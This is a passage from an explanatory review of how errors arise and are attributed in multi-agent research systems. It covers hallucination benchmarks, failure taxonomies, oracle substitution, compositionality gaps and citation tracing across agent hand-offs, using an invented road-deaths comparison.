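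Independent agents could have failed at most about 1.9 times as many tasks as a single agent, because the single agent already failed 53% of them on average. The 17.2-fold figure therefore can't be a ratio of failed tasks.

The current version of the paper defines two factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and Kim, Gu and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing their average failure rates gives 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for a central orchestrator. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra computational work caused by coordination failures. But the paper describes them in places as errors cascading into the final output, which makes the misreading more likely.

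The trace-level factor predicts little about performance, even as a measure of wasted work. In the paper's statistical model, it had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), and its only significant interaction was with a single agent's performance on the same task.

In the same experiment, teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made slightly more. Kim, Gu and colleagues also counted context omissions, where an agent failed to mention something it had already established and now needed. The rate was between 16% and 25% for single agents, 24% for independent teams and 8% for teams with a central orchestrator. An orchestrator can therefore remove omissions as well as create them. The design with the most communication, which combined an orchestrator with messages between workers, had more numerical errors than single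 agents did, as rounding and conversion mistakes passed from one agent to another.

### Errors across whole research runs

Puzzles and running totals leave out most of what a research agent does. DeepHalluBench, the benchmark that Zhan and colleagues built from reconstructed traces, covers planning, searching and writing. A hallucination usually means a claim that the material available to the agent does not support, but Zhan and colleagues use the word for four types of error:

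- Grounding errors are claims that no retrieved source supports (fabrication), or that a retrieved source supports but the cited one does not (misattribution).
- Noise-induced errors occur when the agent retrieves relevant evidence and neglects it.
- Intent errors occur when the agent's plan departs from the user's question or ignores one of its requirements.
- Propagation errors are planned actions that rely on an earlier hallucination.

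Zhan and colleagues deliberately made their 100-question benchmark hard. They ran two open-source agents on several hundred questions and kept the 75 that produced the most hallucinations. They then altered 25 answerable questions so that no answer existed. The rates below therefore describe a stress test, not everyday use.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence (0 to 1) | Actions off the question | Requirements ignored | Actions relying on an earlier hallucination |
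|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No system did best on every measure. Salesforce's agent neglected the least evidence, perhaps because it retrieved less, but it ignored the most requirements. It rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions but got none of the answerable ones right. Gemini treated every unanswerable question as answerable. Small differences in the fabrication column mean little, because the claim checker was wrong on about 5% of claims in one standard test and 13% in another.

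None of the four types is specific to merging. The false conclusion about road deaths would have to be counted as a fabricated claim or as neglect of the footnote, and neglecting a footnote would barely affect the neglect score. To calculate that score, Zhan and colleagues sort the retrieved text into clusters of similar passages. The penalty for ignoring a cluster grows with its relevance and with the number of less relevant clusters that the agent used instead. It also grows with the cluster's size, so a definition that appears once counts for much less than a figure repeated on ten pages.

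### Early pages and repeated facts

Zhan and colleagues describe two biases in how agents use what they find. The first is an anchor effect, in which agents draw mostly on passages from early in the run, even when later searches return more relevant pages. In the road-deaths run, the agent might find a page explaining the counting rules only after it has settled on its figures. The same pattern could occur without bias if the later pages mainly confirm what the agent has already found.

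The second is a homogeneity bias, a preference for facts that many passages repeat. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. The gap appeared in all six systems and remained when Zhan and colleagues compared clusters of nearly equal relevance.

Part of that gap may come from the counting rule, which treats a cluster as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger clusters have more chances to count. If an agent picked passages at random and ignored 84% of single passages, it would ignore only about 59% of clusters of three. The measured gap is smaller than that, so it doesn't establish that agents favour repeated information. Whatever the cause, agents often lose information found in only one or two passages, such as a detail that appears only in a footnote.

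### A domino effect, or the same error repeated

Only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier hallucination, and Zhan and colleagues call propagation relatively rare. But they also describe a domino effect, in which early hallucinations cause later ones, and report that more than 57% of the source errors in Gemini and OpenAI's agent came in the first third of the run.

The two results measure different things. The low percentages are shares of all planned actions. The 20 human-audited runs averaged about 155 actions, so these rates would amount to between zero and three actions per run. The domino analysis looks for links among hallucinations, including links from one false claim to another, which the low percentages leave out. The 57% is the share of chains that began early, not the share of errors that spread.

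A figure just above 57% is about what chance would produce, so it is weak evidence that early errors are especially likely to cause later ones. An early error is followed by more of the run, so there are more later errors it can be linked to. If errors were spread evenly over the run and the links joined random pairs, the earlier error in a pair would fall in the first third about 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). Real errors may not be spread evenly, so this is only a rough baseline.

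The links between errors are also uncertain. Zhan and colleagues link two false claims when a language model trained for entailment tests finds that the first entails the second. Suppose an agent misreads a table and writes "Country B recorded 600 deaths" in its notes and again in its report. The sentences are identical, so the first entails the second. The link would be the same whether the error propagated or not, since the agent may have copied its note, or it may have reopened the page and misread the table again.

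Checking for entailment also misses some real causes of errors. An agent that picks the wrong ministry at the first hop may then report a wrong death count, but "this ministry publishes the figures" does not entail any particular number. The graph of how errors spread can therefore have both false and missing links. The separate check on planned actions avoids part of this problem because a language model judges whether the action builds on the false claim.

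Two annotators traced flagged links back to their supposed sources and checked that the later item depended on the earlier one. But they read only finished traces, so they could not observe what the agent would have done without the first error. As with the missing definition, only reruns could establish that, some with the 600 corrected and some with the error kept. Sinha and colleagues' experiment has this form, so it is stronger evidence that errors cause further errors, though only for sums.

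## Testing the sub-questions and each retrieval step

To find out which stage caused a wrong answer, an auditor can correct one stage's output and rerun the rest. It makes sense to check the plan first, because no correction to a later stage makes up for a gap in the sub-questions. If they leave something out, the agent can answer every one of them correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

### Checking the plan

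In the road-deaths run, the agent planned to look up four death counts and the populations of both countries. To test whether these sub-questions are enough, the auditor assumes that each one gets a true answer and looks for ways the conclusion could still be false. It could be false if the sources count road deaths by different rules, so the plan lacks a sub-question about how each source defines a road death.

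This applies the entailment test to a plan, and the auditor can run it before the agent starts searching. It can catch this synthesis-stage distortion in advance, but only if the auditor or the model doing the check recognizes that definitions may differ.

A plan can also omit part of the question. The user asked about deaths per head, from 2015 to 2024, in two countries, and each of these restrictions has to appear in the sub-questions or in the instructions for combining the answers. Using only total deaths would do no harm in this example, but it would mislead if one population had grown by a third. Checking each restriction is quick and worthwhile, since the systems in DeepHalluBench sometimes ignored such restrictions.

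Finally, each sub-question should include the information it depends on. A sub-agent that receives only "find the same figure for 2024" can't determine which figure or definition the planner was using.

In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) looked for similar faults in the search queries that 11 models wrote while answering chemistry questions. Runs with a vague query ended in a right answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for runs without one. Accuracy was lowest, at 59.2%, in runs with a query about something the question didn't require. The gap was smaller for queries that covered several hops at once: accuracy was 72.3% in runs with such a query and 78.3% in runs without one. Hard questions may produce both vague queries and wrong answers, so these gaps probably overstate how much bad queries reduce accuracy.

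Astaraki and colleagues checked dependencies by testing whether each query mentioned a key entity from the previous step's partial answer. GPT-4o did not mention one in 47.2% of its second queries, though the rate fell in later steps. They interpret these omissions mostly as a healthy change of direction after a weak first guess. A missing entity is therefore a reason to check a step, but it doesn't prove that the step was wrong.

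### What MAST found about instructions and the division of work

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST; Cemri and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. A language model labelled the traces. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises the results as 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the finished task.

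Several of the 14 kinds concern the plan or how agents divide the work. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists their definitions, which include breaking task constraints, acting outside an assigned role, failing to ask for help when information is unclear, and drifting from the objective.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives shares for these categories, which it describes as coming from its own agents' runs. System design accounts for 44.2% of the failures, but this covers more than bad planning, because MAST's system-design group also includes problems such as repeating finished steps and not noticing that the task is complete. Broken task constraints make up only 11.8% of failures and role violations 1.5%. With failures to ask for clarification (6.8%) and drift from the objective (7.4%), the total is 27.5%.

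Even that figure is weak evidence of how often the division of work is at fault. An agent that breaks a constraint has departed from its instructions, but in the road-deaths run the fault would remain even if every sub-agent followed its instructions perfectly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) comes closer to the problem by covering agents that keep their working state private. It adds "scope distortion" and "delegation without integration" to the list of failures. It treats scope distortion as a more specific version of MAST's broken constraints, and matches delegation without integration to an agent ignoring another agent's input.

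The MAST paper concludes that better base models would not be enough to remove all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this passage to support its own design. The conclusion is plausible for the missing sub-question about definitions, since a stronger searcher would only find the four counts faster. But a stronger planner might well ask about definitions, and MAST's labels come from systems built on models that are now old.

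### Isolated sub-questions and faithful reasoning

Earlier work split questions into sub-questions to make a model's reasoning easier to trust. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in a single text, and in the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context.

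The study measured faithfulness, meaning how closely the written reasoning matches the process that produces the answer. Factored decomposition was the most faithful method when the prompt was biased towards a particular answer. Decomposition in a single text was less faithful than ordinary chain of thought on that test, but more faithful when the researchers altered the reasoning and observed the effect on the answer. Its overall advantage over chain of thought depends on giving the two kinds of test equal weight.

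Radhakrishnan and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without more context. Isolation can also keep a model from noticing earlier mistakes, as in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzles. Astaraki and colleagues built an agent that passes a short partial answer from each search to the next, and other researchers have tried rewarding agents for better sub-questions. Neither approach ensures that the sub-questions cover everything the answer depends on.

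### Oracle substitution

Once the plan has passed, the auditor can test the stages that carry it out. Oracle substitution replaces one stage's output with a known correct one to see whether the final answer is repaired. It requires failed runs for which the auditor knows the right answer, the pages that contain the evidence and the facts on those pages. The procedure for each failed run is:

1. Rerun the agent several times with nothing changed. If it now answers correctly, the failure was unstable, and the auditor sets it aside.
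2. If it still fails, give it the right pages in place of the ones it retrieved. A correct answer now points to retrieval.
3. If it fails again, also give it the right facts from those pages. A correct answer now points to extraction, the step of getting facts out of a page.
4. If it fails even with the right facts, the fault lies in composition, the step of combining them, unless the grading is wrong.

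For 100 invented failures, the results might look like this:

| Test | Failures tested | Repaired | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 100 | 10 | Unstable answer |
| Right pages supplied | 90 | 40 | Retrieval |
| Right facts supplied too | 50 | 25 | Extraction |
| None left to try | 25 | – | Composition, or a grading error |

Of the 90 stable failures, 44% are classed as retrieval failures and 28% each as extraction and composition failures. These labels describe which repair worked, which isn't always what went wrong. A run with both a missing page and a faulty comparison is counted in the last row, because supplying the page doesn't repair it. Supplying the right pages also removes the wrong ones, so if the agent had found the right page but was distracted by nine others, the run still counts as a retrieval failure.

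The biggest danger is an incomplete list of facts. Suppose the auditor's list gives 700 deaths for Country B in 2024 but omits the 24-hour definition. The orchestrator will again conclude that B did better, and the table will attribute the error to the orchestrator's composition, although nobody could reach the right answer from those facts. If the auditor adds the definition and the conclusion changes, the error came from an earlier stage that lost the definition. If the conclusion stays the same, the orchestrator can't make the comparison even with all the facts it needs.

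### A worked version with controls

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used substitution to study how six models fail at mathematics. For each of 354 problems, a stronger model wrote a roadmap of intermediate steps and a separate list of their answers. Each of the six models tried each problem eight times unaided, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with the roadmap and the answers. It also tried each step on its own. A problem or step counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct.

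Any extra text might help or distract a model, so the experiment also included unhelpful roadmaps. One model solved 96 problems unaided, 123 with the right roadmap, and 140 with the right roadmap and answers. It still solved 96 when given general advice to break the problem into parts, and only 78 when given a roadmap for a different problem. With the right roadmap but answers from other problems, it solved 119. The improvement came from relevant information, mostly the roadmap. An auditor could run a similar control on a research agent by giving it pages from an unrelated question.

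The most common failure for every model was solving each step on its own but never the whole problem, even with all the help. This "composition gap" occurred in 33–48% of the problems, or 24–37% after Wang, Ma and colleagues removed cases that a language model had flagged as grading errors.

These shares don't carry over to ordinary problems. The researchers selected problems that one small model failed unaided even though it could solve every step, which is the pattern they were looking for. The roadmap also omits the last step, because its answer is practically the answer to the whole problem, so a model may fail because that step itself is hard.

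Closer inspection also cast doubt on some apparent composition failures. Wang, Ma and colleagues took 18 problems they had labelled genuine composition failures and gave a different small model all the steps and their answers. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the 18 had a faulty reference answer, and a separate audit found roadmaps that omitted a step needed to connect the others. At least one failure looked genuine. The small model solved both steps in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem all eight times when given both answers. Another model given the same help solved it in six of eight attempts.

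### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the idea that a model can know the facts a question depends on and still answer it incorrectly. In 2022 they tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, each of which required the model to recall two facts without any search. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the result on newer models with questions such as the birth year of a book's author. It defines the compositionality gap as the proportion of examples in which the model answers both sub-questions correctly but the combined question incorrectly.

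Suppose a model answers both sub-questions correctly for 60 out of 100 questions, but gets the combined question wrong for 24 of those 60. The gap is 24% of all the questions, or 40% of those for which the model answered both sub-questions correctly. The second figure is the better measure of composition, because the first also falls when the model answers fewer sub-questions correctly.

Both figures assume that if a model answers a sub-question correctly once, it will do so again. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts correctly 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent. It then recalls both 64% of the time. Even if it combined facts perfectly, it would fail 36% of the combined questions whose parts it had already answered correctly.

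*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a double gate. Its 390 questions cover the dates and order of historical events, and each requires between 2 and 11 facts. A question passes the first gate only if the model gives the right answer about each fact, however the researchers word the question about that fact. It passes the second if the model also answers every sub-question correctly in isolation. The measure of composition failure is the share of questions that pass both gates but that the model still gets wrong.

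The first gate removed 15–44% of the cases that the second gate alone would have let through, but it lowered the measured failure rate by only 2.5–9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unstable knowledge therefore caused some error in the old measure but explained only a small part of the gap.

Three small models that knew the facts about equally well failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions whose sub-questions they had answered correctly. Each model had between 17 and 25 such questions, and the 47% is 9 out of 19. Of the apparent composition failures reviewed, 28% were grading or formatting errors.

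Much of the gap came from the standard prompt, which asked for at most four sentences of reasoning. When Yu, Xing and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, it solved 23 of 32 questions that it had failed. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a mechanism for failures without written reasoning. Small models trained from scratch failed when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own and not as part of a chain.

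One small test is closer to an orchestrator's situation because it put all the facts in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered every sub-question correctly in 36 of 165 cases. According to the paper, it then failed the combined question in 88.9% of those 36 cases, but the figures for the individual task types add up to 28 failures, or 78%. Both rates are high, but they come from one older model on puzzles about kinship, directions and numbers.

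The double gate is also useful for auditing research agents. Before attributing a bad comparison to the orchestrator, an auditor can ask the agent for B's 2024 deaths five times in different words. If it returns 700 three times and 600 twice, an unstable lookup may be the only cause of the wrong comparison.

### When the evidence is there and the answer is wrong

Research agents search for facts instead of recalling them. Astaraki and colleagues studied composition in that setting by giving 11 models 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops under three conditions. Average accuracy was 37.2% from memory alone, 69.1% when the models received all the right paragraphs at once, and 80.9% when they searched for themselves in up to five rounds.

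In the last condition, an average of 87.3% of the wrong answers were composition failures. This broad category covers cases where the right entity or claim appeared in the text retrieved in at least one round, and the agent then chose a different entity, described the right one too vaguely or merged several, even if it hadn't found the whole chain of evidence.

The label can also depend on small differences in wording. In the paper's example, the agent retrieved one passage that mentioned "uranium chemistry" and another that mentioned "actinide chemists", then answered "actinide chemistry". Uranium is an actinide, so the answer is imprecise, but this is a much milder failure than a false comparison.

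When Astaraki and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent had retrieved every hop, the average fell to 58.6%, which they present as a share of all wrong answers. If so, in another 28.7% of wrong answers the retrieved text contained the answer, but the agent had not retrieved a page needed to recognise it. Oracle substitution would attribute many of these cases to retrieval. In the invented example, if the retrieved text contained the right answer in 65 of the 90 stable failures, the broad definition could put 72% of these failures under composition, compared with 28% in the table.

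A failure rate measured as a share of wrong answers is also a poor way to compare agents. The composition failure rate was 94.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71.8% for GPT-5, but they had similar numbers of these failures, 175 and 163. GPT-5's rate was lower mainly because it had more failures of other kinds. Improving an agent's search can therefore raise its composition failure rate even if the agent combines facts just as well as before.

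### How searching can beat ideal evidence

It seems odd that models did better by searching than when given the right paragraphs. The supplied text was short, about 750 tokens for a four-hop question, and included no irrelevant documents. Astaraki and colleagues found no sign that searching's advantage came mainly from questions with long evidence.

Most of the gain came from reasoning. Given the paragraphs, GPT-4o answered in about ten tokens and was right 56.3% of the time. When asked to reason step by step over the same paragraphs, it was right 78.1% of the time, close to the 82.0% it reached by searching. In all three models tested this way, step-by-step reasoning accounted for about four-fifths of the gain.

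That leaves three to four percentage points to explain. Astaraki and colleagues attribute them to evidence arriving gradually, since each round gives the model a partial answer to build on and a narrower question to answer. The agent may also have found passages that stated a fact more clearly than the paragraphs used to write the question. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

In oracle substitution, an agent's performance with ideal evidence isn't an upper limit on what it can achieve. If the original agent reasoned at length and the rerun requires an immediate answer, the rerun may fail for that reason alone, and the auditor will wrongly blame extraction or composition. The rerun should give the agent as much room to reason as it had originally.

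### Pages that lack the needed fact

The right page may not contain the fact the agent needs. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined 6,401 hops from MuSiQue, a benchmark that links single-fact questions into chains. At each hop, their agent, which used GPT-4.1-mini, retrieved three passages by keyword. An LLM judge then decided whether everything retrieved so far could answer the sub-question. One example they gave the judge pairs a sub-question about where Trey Parker was born with a passage that says only that he co-created *South Park*.

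In 30.7% of the hops, the agent had not retrieved the passage that the benchmark marks as correct. In another 27.3%, it had the passage, but the judge found that the needed fact was missing. Mo and colleagues call this second group extraction failures and report that they make up 47% of all deficiencies.

The name is misleading because the agent usually hadn't overlooked anything. In 97.7% of these cases, none of the passages in the collection that contained the answer stated the needed fact. A better reader couldn't have extracted it, so the fault lies with the collection or the benchmark's choice of supporting passage. The judge may also be partly at fault. It agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample, but most of its mistakes came from being too strict.

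The 47% also depends on counting every passage the agent had accumulated as retrieved. In a stricter hop-by-hop comparison, the agent had the marked passage at 3,275 hops, and the judge found the fact missing at 598 of them, or about 9% of all hops and 18% of those the judge called unanswerable. On this count, missing passages are by far the bigger problem, and the problem grows along the chain. The needed fact was available at 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops.

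The results of searching again support the distinction between the two kinds of failure. When Mo and colleagues fetched 20 candidate passages and kept the best three, accuracy rose by 25.3 percentage points in cases where the passage had been missing. Searching again made almost no difference in cases where the passage was present but lacked the fact.

Astaraki and colleagues blame composition for most failures, while the stricter count here points to retrieval. The results are compatible because one agent retrieved ten passages per round with a search model built for chemistry and the other retrieved three by keyword. How failures divide among stages depends on the agent and the questions, so an auditor has to measure it for each system.

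### Missing and surplus hops

An agent that has all the evidence it needs can still take the wrong steps in reasoning from it. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) compared the steps in a model's written reasoning with those the question requires. They call each use of a distinct document a hop. Six models answered questions from three benchmarks using documents supplied with each question, and people sorted 1,080 of the answers into seven categories. The table illustrates the categories with an invented question that takes two hops, first to find the ministry that publishes B's road deaths and then to read its figure.

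| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Finds the ministry and reads its table |
| Right number, some wrong | Finds the ministry but reads another country's table |
| Too few, all correct | Finds the ministry and stops |
| Too few, some wrong | Reads only about the wrong ministry |
| Too many, irrelevant hops at the end | Reads the table, then an article on car sales |
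| Too many, irrelevant hops earlier | Reads about car sales before finding the ministry |
| Question misread | Looks for deaths at work |

Extra hops were the most persistent problem across models and benchmarks. Irrelevant documents were associated with wrong answers more often when they appeared early in the reasoning than when they appeared at the end. Models also had more trouble following longer chains. The smallest Llama model took a fully correct route on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions.

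Yadav and colleagues separately marked "overthinking", which covers unnecessary detail and repeated checks of the same point. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three benchmarks, it appeared in 37% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and 62% of the smallest Qwen model's. They call overthinking a systematic source of wrong answers. But a difficult question could equally cause both the overthinking and the wrong answer, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

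A model can also reach a right answer without a fully correct route. DeepSeek-R1 did very well on MuSiQue, although a much smaller share of its routes were fully correct. Some of its answers may have come from steps that its written reasoning doesn't show, as in the chain-of-thought experiments described earlier.

An auditor should be especially careful about penalising a research agent for extra hops. If the reference route for the road-deaths question contains only the pages with the counts and populations, a visit to the ministry's methods page looks irrelevant, even though that page would have revealed the 24-hour rule.

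Automating these labels saves a lot of time, but the results are uneven. GPT-4.1-mini listed the hops and then chose a category. Its labels matched human labels on 74–93% of answers from the easiest benchmark but only 47–78% from MuSiQue, depending on the model being tested.

### From short answers to reports

Oracle substitution needs a correct output for every stage, and short-answer benchmarks provide one. MuSiQue supplies the sub-questions, the intermediate answers and the supporting passages. Astaraki and colleagues chose a benchmark with short answers because grades for longer answers depend more on style. On such a benchmark, an auditor can learn whether an agent finds a page, reads a fact correctly and carries it to the next hop.

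These benchmarks are much less useful for testing whether an agent can write a good plan. Their questions come with a known chain of sub-questions, which is complete by construction when the question was built by linking single facts. A user's question has no such list, and several different plans may be equally good.

The merging is also simpler. One comparison question that Yadav and colleagues use asks which of two men lived longer, given their years of birth and death. The agent only has to subtract and compare, because a year means the same thing in both biographies. In the road-deaths question the subtraction is just as easy, but the hard part is noticing that the numbers measure different things. An agent could answer every lifespan question correctly and still fail to notice this.

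An auditor can partly test a report by treating one of its conclusions as a short-answer question, as in the rerun with and without the 24-hour definition. This works for a conclusion with a known answer, but not for a judgement that the evidence is mixed or for the choice of what to leave out of a summary.

An agent can also answer a short question correctly without finding all the evidence a report would need. Astaraki and colleagues' agents answered correctly in 49.2% of the runs where they never retrieved a page for at least one required hop. In one of these runs, the agent found documents for the first and last of three hops but nothing about the helicene compound that connected them, and it still named the right kind of material. The benchmark counts that run as a success, but in a report with citations, the agent would have had no source for the middle step of its argument.

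## Tracing a claim through the hand-offs between agents

Oracle substitution needs correct outputs, which are rarely available for a long report on a user's question. An auditor can still trace errors with the local test of Hirsch and colleagues, which compares each agent's output with that agent's inputs. When a sentence in the final report fails a check, the auditor tests the agent that wrote it, then the agents that supplied its material, until a hand-off fails the test or the auditor reaches the original page.

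### The test at a single hand-off

The test takes one sentence from an agent's output, along with everything the agent received from other agents and from its search tools. An LLM judge then works through five steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the verdict is hallucination and the test ends.
2. It works out which citations belong to each passage, since a citation may appear a sentence or two away.
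3. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the verdict is uncited input reliance.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the verdict is uncited output.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the verdict is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence passes.

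A program checks that the copied passages match the input word for word, and the judge may retry up to five times. In the road-deaths run, the four verdicts could arise like this:

| Verdict | The researcher's note | The orchestrator's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | B had 700 deaths in 2024, citing B's 2024 page | B had 700 deaths in 2024, mostly on motorways, citing the same page |
| Uncited input reliance | B had 700 deaths in 2024, with no citation | B had 700 deaths in 2024, citing B's 2024 page |
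| Uncited output | B had 700 deaths in 2024, citing B's 2024 page | B had 700 deaths in 2024, with no citation |
| Insufficient citations | B had 1,000 deaths in 2015 and 700 in 2024, citing a page for each | B's deaths fell from 1,000 to 700, citing only the 2024 page |

Only a hallucination verdict means the agent's input doesn't support the content. The other three verdicts concern citations, and a sentence that receives one may well be true. The last step is also stricter than it needs to be. If a note cites two pages for one figure, the passage counts only if the sentence repeats both citations, even when either page alone would support the figure.

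### From the report back to the page

Tracing begins with the whole report. For each sentence, the judge decides whether it needs a citation and whether the cited pages support it. Hirsch and colleagues take those pages from the trace, so paywalls and later changes to the pages don't affect the result.

If a sentence fails, the local test is run first on the agent that wrote the report. If that agent fails, the error is attributed to it and the search ends. If it passes, the test is repeated on the agent that wrote each supporting passage. The search can therefore find several errors behind a sentence that draws on several notes, whereas earlier methods, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), assume a single decisive error.

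In one AI-Q run, the search tool summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office. The summary included commitments to share tracking data and add it to joint databases, which none of the pages mentioned. The researcher agent repeated the claim with links to the pages, and the orchestrator summarised the researcher's note faithfully, so the final report cited real articles for an invented claim. Both agents passed the local test, so the trace led back to the search tool.

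AI-Q's safeguard would probably not catch this. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a check that compares citations with retrieved sources and removes URLs it can't verify. These articles were real, and the system had retrieved them.

More accurate copying wouldn't correct an error already in the message. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had agents restate a brief containing twelve facts, each seeing only the previous agent's version. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived six hand-offs. In a separate test with a small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third hand-off. The wrong name survived the remaining three hand-offs in 83–100% of the chains, depending on the message format. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so no later agent could have corrected it from the text alone.

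### Tracing the false comparison

Suppose the road-deaths report states that "Country B cut road deaths per head by 30%, against 25% in Country A", and cites the four pages with the counts and the population statistics. The researcher's notes give all the figures but omit the 24-hour definition of a road death.

The judge first finds the counts and populations in the notes. Together they support the sentence, because the arithmetic is right. Each passage has a citation, so the second and third steps reveal no fault. The sentence repeats all the citations, so it also passes the last two steps. The orchestrator has made no error by this test.

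The whole-report test could still catch the problem, because its judge reads the cited pages and might notice the footnote. Tracing would then move back through the researcher and the searcher, which would probably pass too, and end at the page without finding an agent at fault. This result helps an auditor, because a sentence that isn't supported by its sources even though every hand-off passed may have lost a qualification along the way. Hirsch and colleagues leave these cases out of their blame figures, which cover only errors they could attribute to an agent.

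The comparison might not reach that stage. The prompt that decides whether a sentence needs a citation exempts conclusions and inferences drawn from earlier information in the report. If the report lists the four counts and then compares them, the judge may classify the comparison as an inference and skip it. The prompt for testing support is lenient too, because it rates a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it has support. The method also excludes tables, where a report might well put a comparison of two countries.

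An auditor could test every conclusion, even one that doesn't seem to need a citation, and write out its unstated assumptions as separate sentences to test, as in the provenance graph. The judge would then find no support in the notes for "All four counts use the same definition" and would label it a hallucination at the orchestrator.

### Results for three systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for research reports. They tested up to ten sentences per agent for each question, or about 200 for most agents. The table shows the citation recall of the final reports and the share of each agent's sampled sentences that failed the local test.

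| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Failures: snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Failures: summaries of one page | none produced | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Failures: summaries of several pages | 62.0% | none produced | none produced |
| Failures: researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Failures: reporter's draft | no reporter | 61.6% | no reporter |
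| Failures: orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, agents that worked from one page made few errors, while the researcher agents, which combine several sources, made many. Part of the gap comes from the test, because a page nearly always supports a snippet copied from it. A one-page summary automatically gets that page as its citation, so it can fail only by adding content the page doesn't support. But the test doesn't explain the whole gap, since AI-Q's summaries of several pages also inherit their citations, and 62% of their sampled sentences failed.

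The agents also run on different models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of combining sources. Two comparisons suggest that combining sources raises the failure rate. MS-Agent's single-page summaries have the lowest failure rate in the study, even though they are written by its weakest model, GPT-5 nano. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and its failure rate rises from 14.9% for single-page summaries to 50.0% for the researcher and 92.5% for the orchestrator. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

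The three recall figures reflect different kinds of failure. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite the internal number of a note, which means nothing to a reader, so the method discards the citation even if the note supports the claim. A developer could fix that fairly easily. TrajectoryKit's problem is worse. Hallucinations make up 95% of its report errors, and its orchestrator often invents a precise statistic and attributes it to a source.

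### Why AI-Q's orchestrator gets most of the blame

In AI-Q, 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences fail, less than half the researcher's rate, but the orchestrator is blamed for 84.7% of the errors that reached the report. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators.

Suppose an AI-Q report has 100 sentences that need citations. At a recall of 58.7%, about 41 fail. If each failure leads to one error, the orchestrator causes 84.7% of the 41, or 35. Based on its own failure rate, we would expect about 31, so the two results roughly agree. The orchestrator writes every sentence of the report, so all its errors there reach the reader, while many errors in the researcher's notes concern material that the orchestrator never uses.

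The researcher's small share may have other causes too. The orchestrator may pick out the better-supported parts of the notes, and it receives source snippets along with them. A sentence that fails the local test may also pass against the full page. In one example from Hirsch and colleagues, the orchestrator added details missing from its input, some of which appeared on the cited page. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model was already familiar with the subject.

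The order of the search also makes late agents more likely to be blamed. Suppose the researcher misreads B's 700 deaths as 600 and cites B's page, and the orchestrator repeats the 600 without a citation. The report's sentence fails, so the search tests the orchestrator first. The researcher's note supports the 600, but the orchestrator has dropped the citation, so the verdict is uncited output and the search stops before it reaches the misreading. If a developer then makes the orchestrator keep its citations, the report will cite B's page for the wrong number.

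The 84.7% comes from attributing 200 of about 236 errors to the orchestrator. The tracing stopped at the orchestrator for all 200, so it shows that the orchestrator's hand-off was faulty, but not that the earlier agents had done their work correctly. Around 140 of the 200 were citation errors, which can easily hide an earlier mistake in the content, so much of the result could be affected. Continuing the search after a citation error would help settle whether earlier agents were at fault, as would comparing the results with methods that look for the earliest error.

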